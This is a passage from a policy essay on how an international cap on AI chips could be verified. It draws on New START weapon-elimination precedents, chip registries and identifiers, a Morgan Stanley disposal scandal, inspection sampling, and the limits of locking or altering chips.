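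The way the limit failed is still worrying, because miners could recover full speed by installing the new software, without altering their cards. The Air Force, by contrast, would have to restore its converted B-52Hs one at a time. If a state found a similar flaw in a lock on its AI chips, it might be able to unlock all of them within days. The time needed to restore locked chips could therefore be long at first and become very short once someone found a flaw.

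Until locks are secure, the proposals rely on people watching the chips. The MIRI draft calls for inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in declared facilities. Where these measures are not enough, owners would have to switch off the hardware while inspectors or other approved methods confirmed that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a full shutdown reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. A shutdown is also quick to reverse, and switched-off chips would stay on the register, much as an empty launcher stayed on the New START count.

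## What a certificate of removal for AI hardware would have to establish

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a state that destroys surplus AI chips to file a destruction certificate with the agreement's technical body, but it leaves the details to a future annex. The weapons dispute suggests what the annex would have to settle. Washington and Moscow disagreed about how thoroughly the owner had to disable a weapon and who decided when the work was sufficient, and their arrangements for rechecking lasted no longer than the treaty. A chip certificate also has to establish which chip it covers, whereas a submarine's identity was seldom in doubt.

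### Which chip it was

H100s look alike, so a state could pass off scrap from gaming cards as chips from its register, or present the same scrap twice. START I inspectors faced a milder form of this problem when they confirmed a bomber's type before its owner cut off the tail.

Most proposals rely on a registry. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners register each chip and its location with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. The MIRI draft would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, so that the technical body could approve the move and inspectors could watch it. An article in Asterisk magazine proposed a registry that would track damaged and retired chips as well.

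*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes allowing advanced chips only in production plants, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities", or in transit between them for a limited time. New START had a similar rule for spare missiles. Under such a rule, a chip found anywhere else is a violation whatever its condition, and inspectors do not have to work out what the owner meant to do with it.

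A registry needs identifying numbers that an owner cannot move from one object to another, so stickers are not enough. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers worth billions of dollars to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers after shipping the real ones away. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and an accomplice loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas. The same replicas allegedly went undetected in a later Commerce Department audit.

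A number inside the chip is much harder to fake. Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that manufacturers commonly burn an identifier into tiny fuses on each chip before packaging it. The identifier records the chip's production lot, its wafer (the silicon disc it was cut from) and its position on that wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Nobody can reconnect a blown fuse, so a forger could spoil the number but could not replace it with a chosen one without opening the package and rebuilding the circuit.

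Cankaya infers, without confirmation from the company, that TSMC has kept a list of these numbers. The post proposes that TSMC publish a mathematical fingerprint of the list, which would reveal none of the entries but would no longer match the list if anyone changed one. Inspectors could then compare a certificate with a production record that neither government could have edited afterward. The list would not cover chips from other manufacturers, including China's own.

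Researchers who favor an audited international registry acknowledged that it could lead to a black market in untraceable "ghost chips", according to eeNews Europe. The parties could make defacing identifiers less useful by treating any chip with an unreadable number as undeclared.

### The certificates that already exist

Companies that dispose of old computers already issue certificates of destruction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) describes how this system failed at a Morgan Stanley subsidiary. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

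In 2016, the firm hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to clear out two data centers. Under the contract, a specialist company was supposed to wipe the equipment, resell what it could and supply certificates for anything it destroyed. Early in the job, the movers dropped the specialist and began selling unwiped hard drives to another company, which issued "certificates of indemnification". These meant only that the buyer had taken possession of the devices and the risk of losing them. The movers emailed them to the firm as certificates of destruction, and the firm did not review them.

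The firm found out in October 2017, when a computer consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of the drives in an online auction and could read the firm's data on them. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order almost five years later. The firm agreed to pay a $35 million penalty (SEC, 2022).

A smaller incident in the same order is just as relevant to chips. In 2017 the movers supplied a certificate for 61 servers, although the firm's rules required it to identify each of the 244 hard drives inside them. The firm asked for a corrected certificate, but the serial numbers on it did not match the firm's records. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so the firm had to use information from the manufacturers to resolve the mismatch.

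A certificate for AI chips should list each chip rather than just each server, since a server often holds eight. The parties should agree in advance on which number identifies a chip. Someone other than the disposal company should compare the certificate with the register while the chips' remains still exist.

The disposal industry also has a different purpose, which is to prove to customers that their data is gone. Wiping a drive does that as well as shredding it, and Morgan Stanley's contract allowed resale. Wiping would not be enough to remove an AI chip from a cap, because the chip could still train a model.

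### What state the chip has to be in

New START never specified how hard a converted weapon had to be to restore, and the two governments argued about that for years.

If the owner destroys a chip, the certificate has to specify which parts were destroyed. Cutting up a server or its circuit boards would prove little, because Chinese workshops have already moved graphics processors onto new boards. The owner would have to break the processor's silicon and the memory in the same package, parts that few companies can make. The owner could probably keep the racks and power supplies, much as the owner of a scrapped bomber could keep the engines.

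A certificate for altered chips could give a measured limit, such as the fastest rate at which the chips can exchange data, and an estimate of how long it would take to restore them. The parties could test the estimate by giving some altered chips to engineers and timing their attempts to restore them. They could also borrow the comparison in the Chemical Weapons Convention and require that an altered chip be no easier to use in a large training run than a processor not designed for training. Removing replaceable network equipment would not meet that standard, but disabling links inside the chip might.

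Scher and Thiergart describe restricting existing chips to inference through firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licences. These measures would leave the calculating circuits intact, so there would be no altered circuit to certify. A compute cap could treat these locked chips as New START treated empty launch tubes, with one limit for chips that are free to train models and a higher limit for those chips and locked chips combined. Owners would still gain by locking chips, and nobody would have to certify that the chips were gone.

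### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could not tell from examining a launch tube how long it would stay sealed. Destroying chips avoids this problem, but inspectors have to be sure that the owner destroyed every chip it listed. They may not need to check each one.

Suppose a state declares that it has destroyed 100,000 chips, but 1 percent of them, or 1,000, still exist. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of missing the fraud, so inspectors who make 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one surviving chip.

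A thousand surviving chips would be a serious violation. On the assumptions in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. They cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. The table shows how many checks inspectors would need to detect smaller and larger frauds.

| Chips that survive out of 100,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for the survivors to reach 10^24 operations, if they are H100s |
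|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | About 1 day |
| 1,000 | About 300 | About 12 days |
| 100 | About 3,000 | About 4 months |
| 16 | About 17,000 | About 2 years |

Sampling detects large frauds well but small ones poorly, which is tolerable because a few chips take much longer to do forbidden work.

The calculation makes strong assumptions. Inspectors must choose the numbers themselves, at random, from the complete list, after the owner reports that it has finished. For each number, the owner must produce remains that inspectors can match to that chip, which is impossible if it has mixed all the shredded chips in one drum. Inspectors must also recognize every substitute. If they spotted only half of the fakes, 300 checks would have about a 78 percent chance of finding the fraud.

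Inspectors may find it simpler to read each chip's identifier and watch the chip go into the shredder. At one minute per chip, 100,000 chips would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a month for ten people. The labor would cost little compared with the roughly $3 billion the chips cost when new. Inspectors would then use sampling as a safeguard for chips that owners destroyed before the inspectors arrived.

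Inspectors can sample altered and locked chips more easily, because the chips still exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests New START's 18 inspections a year as a model for inspecting data centers. The number of items checked per visit matters as much as the number of visits. Russia could recheck only one converted Trident tube per visit, while a team in a data center could test hundreds of chips. For altered chips, inspectors could run a standard program to check the limit stated on the certificate. For locked chips, they would rely largely on what the firmware reported, and a state that had defeated the lock might also be able to falsify the report.

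Location checks could help between visits. In one method, trusted servers at known places send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometers away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared several methods and rated this one, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most robust and feasible. It also cautioned that location checks have significant shortcomings.

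A check that relies on a chip's reply cannot confirm that the chip is gone, because a working chip that is switched off in a warehouse is as silent as a destroyed one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the method gives little information about chips in shipping or storage. It also notes that owners can stage remote video inspections more easily than physical visits, for example by using AI to generate the video.

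### Who decides

New START let the owner eliminate or convert a weapon over the other side's objections, whereas START I sometimes required both sides to agree on the method first. The MIRI draft is closer to START I, because an owner cannot unilaterally remove a chip from the count.

Destroying the chips leaves the least to judge. Inspectors from both sides could sign a record of the identifiers they read and the remains they saw, and any dispute would be about facts. If the chips are altered instead, the parties might accept every measurement and still disagree about how long it would take to restore them. They should use a trial batch to settle that question, with a deadline for objections, before the owner alters the rest.

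Approval of a lock could only be provisional, since someone may find a flaw later. A party that demonstrates a flaw to the technical body should be able to put every chip with that lock back on the count. But if both countries used the same lock, the one that found the flaw might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Russia and the United States both knew that a crew could unbolt a hatch, so New START did not have this problem.

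Russia and the United States each had their own inspectors, but some of the evidence about chips would come from the companies that make them. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, equivalent to about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. The results are meant for U.S. Commerce Department audits, so China would have little reason to accept them as proof of American reductions. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors, but it also serves American export controls, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's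 access to AI chips*.

CSET recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Morgan Stanley's movers had such a conflict, because they sold the equipment and also supplied the paperwork on what had happened to it. Under a cap, both governments would have to trust the third party.

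### How long the checks continue

The lapse in New START inspections left more than enough time to restore weapons unseen. Checks on destroyed chips can end once inspectors have matched the remains to the register. Altered chips need checks for as long as they remain useful, at intervals shorter than the time needed to restore them. For locked chips, that means almost continuous checks. A ten-year period of access, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would outlast most AI chips.

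As a second illustration, suppose a party is at its cap of 100,000 chips and also has 30,000 locked chips that do not count toward it. The party can restore 1,000 chips a day, and inspectors come every 30 days. If it starts just after a visit, it can restore all 30,000 before the next one and be 30 percent over the cap, which would be impossible if it had destroyed them.

If the restored chips were H100s and each began training the day it was restored, they would complete about 4 × 10^25 operations in the 30 days, under the MIRI draft's assumptions. That is about 40 times the draft's limit and ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Weekly visits would reduce the excess to 7,000 chips, or 7 percent. They would help less if the owner found a flaw that opened every lock at once, because the owner could then be 30 percent over the cap on the first day.

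The owner might also unlock the chips, use them and lock them again before the inspectors returned. If an air force secretly restored a converted bomber for a month and then converted it back without anyone having used it, the rival country would be no worse off. But an owner who secretly trained a new model for a month would still have the model after locking the chips again. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable record of what the locked chips had done since the last visit, as well as a check of their current condition.

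### When the agreement ends

New START's limits and inspection rights expired together. An agreement on chips could end the same way, so the certificate should make clear what would remain afterward.

After a cap expired, a party that had destroyed its surplus chips would have to buy or make new ones to replace them. Controls on production would probably end with the cap, so the delay would depend on how quickly factories could supply replacements. A party that had altered its chips could use them again once it had restored them. If restoration took a year, the other parties would have a year to respond, but only if they knew that the work had begun. The agreement could allow inspections of altered chips to continue for a fixed period after the cap expired.

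When cooperation stops, the effect on locked chips depends on who controls the lock. If the owner holds the key, the chips in the illustration would be back in unrestricted use within 30 days. If other parties control the licences, the chips would soon stop working, including any that serve hospitals and banks, and this could make the end of an agreement more dangerous. The parties should decide whether a lock will open or close in that situation before anyone installs it.

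### Where launchers are a poor guide

Satellites could count silos and photograph scrapped bombers, but they cannot count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary-looking cooling equipment. Their 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection rests on a test of one computer program, which missed every data center below that size in its sample. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

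A certificate of removal covers only declared chips. In the sampling example, 300 checks could find a shortfall of 1,000, but an undeclared stock of 50,000 would be fifty times as large, and checking the declared scrap would never reveal it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* aims to verify that there are "not many" advanced chips at undeclared locations, a looser standard than New START's exact totals. The problem is worst when an agreement starts. If the parties tracked all new chips from the factory, they would only have to search for the old ones.

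A chip can also do permitted and restricted work on the same day, and changing from one to the other takes only new software. New START could treat a submarine tube as either converted or not, because the crew could not switch it back and forth at sea. For chips that remain in use, inspectors have to verify the work as well as the hardware. Harack and colleagues found that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment in new infrastructure.

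Unlike the launchers, which governments owned, many of the chips belong to companies. The MIRI draft would let companies keep their chips under monitoring. Its commentary suggests that the American government could use eminent domain, which requires compensation, to bring chips into monitored facilities. The government would presumably also have to pay for chips it ordered companies to destroy, which gives it a reason to prefer locks.

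Companies also lose track of equipment. According to an SEC order, Morgan Stanley could not find 42 storage devices from its branch offices when it checked its records. Navies, by contrast, could count their declared missile tubes at the dock. Under a compute cap, a government could sign a false certificate in good faith because a contractor had misled one of its companies, and its rival could not easily distinguish that from cheating.
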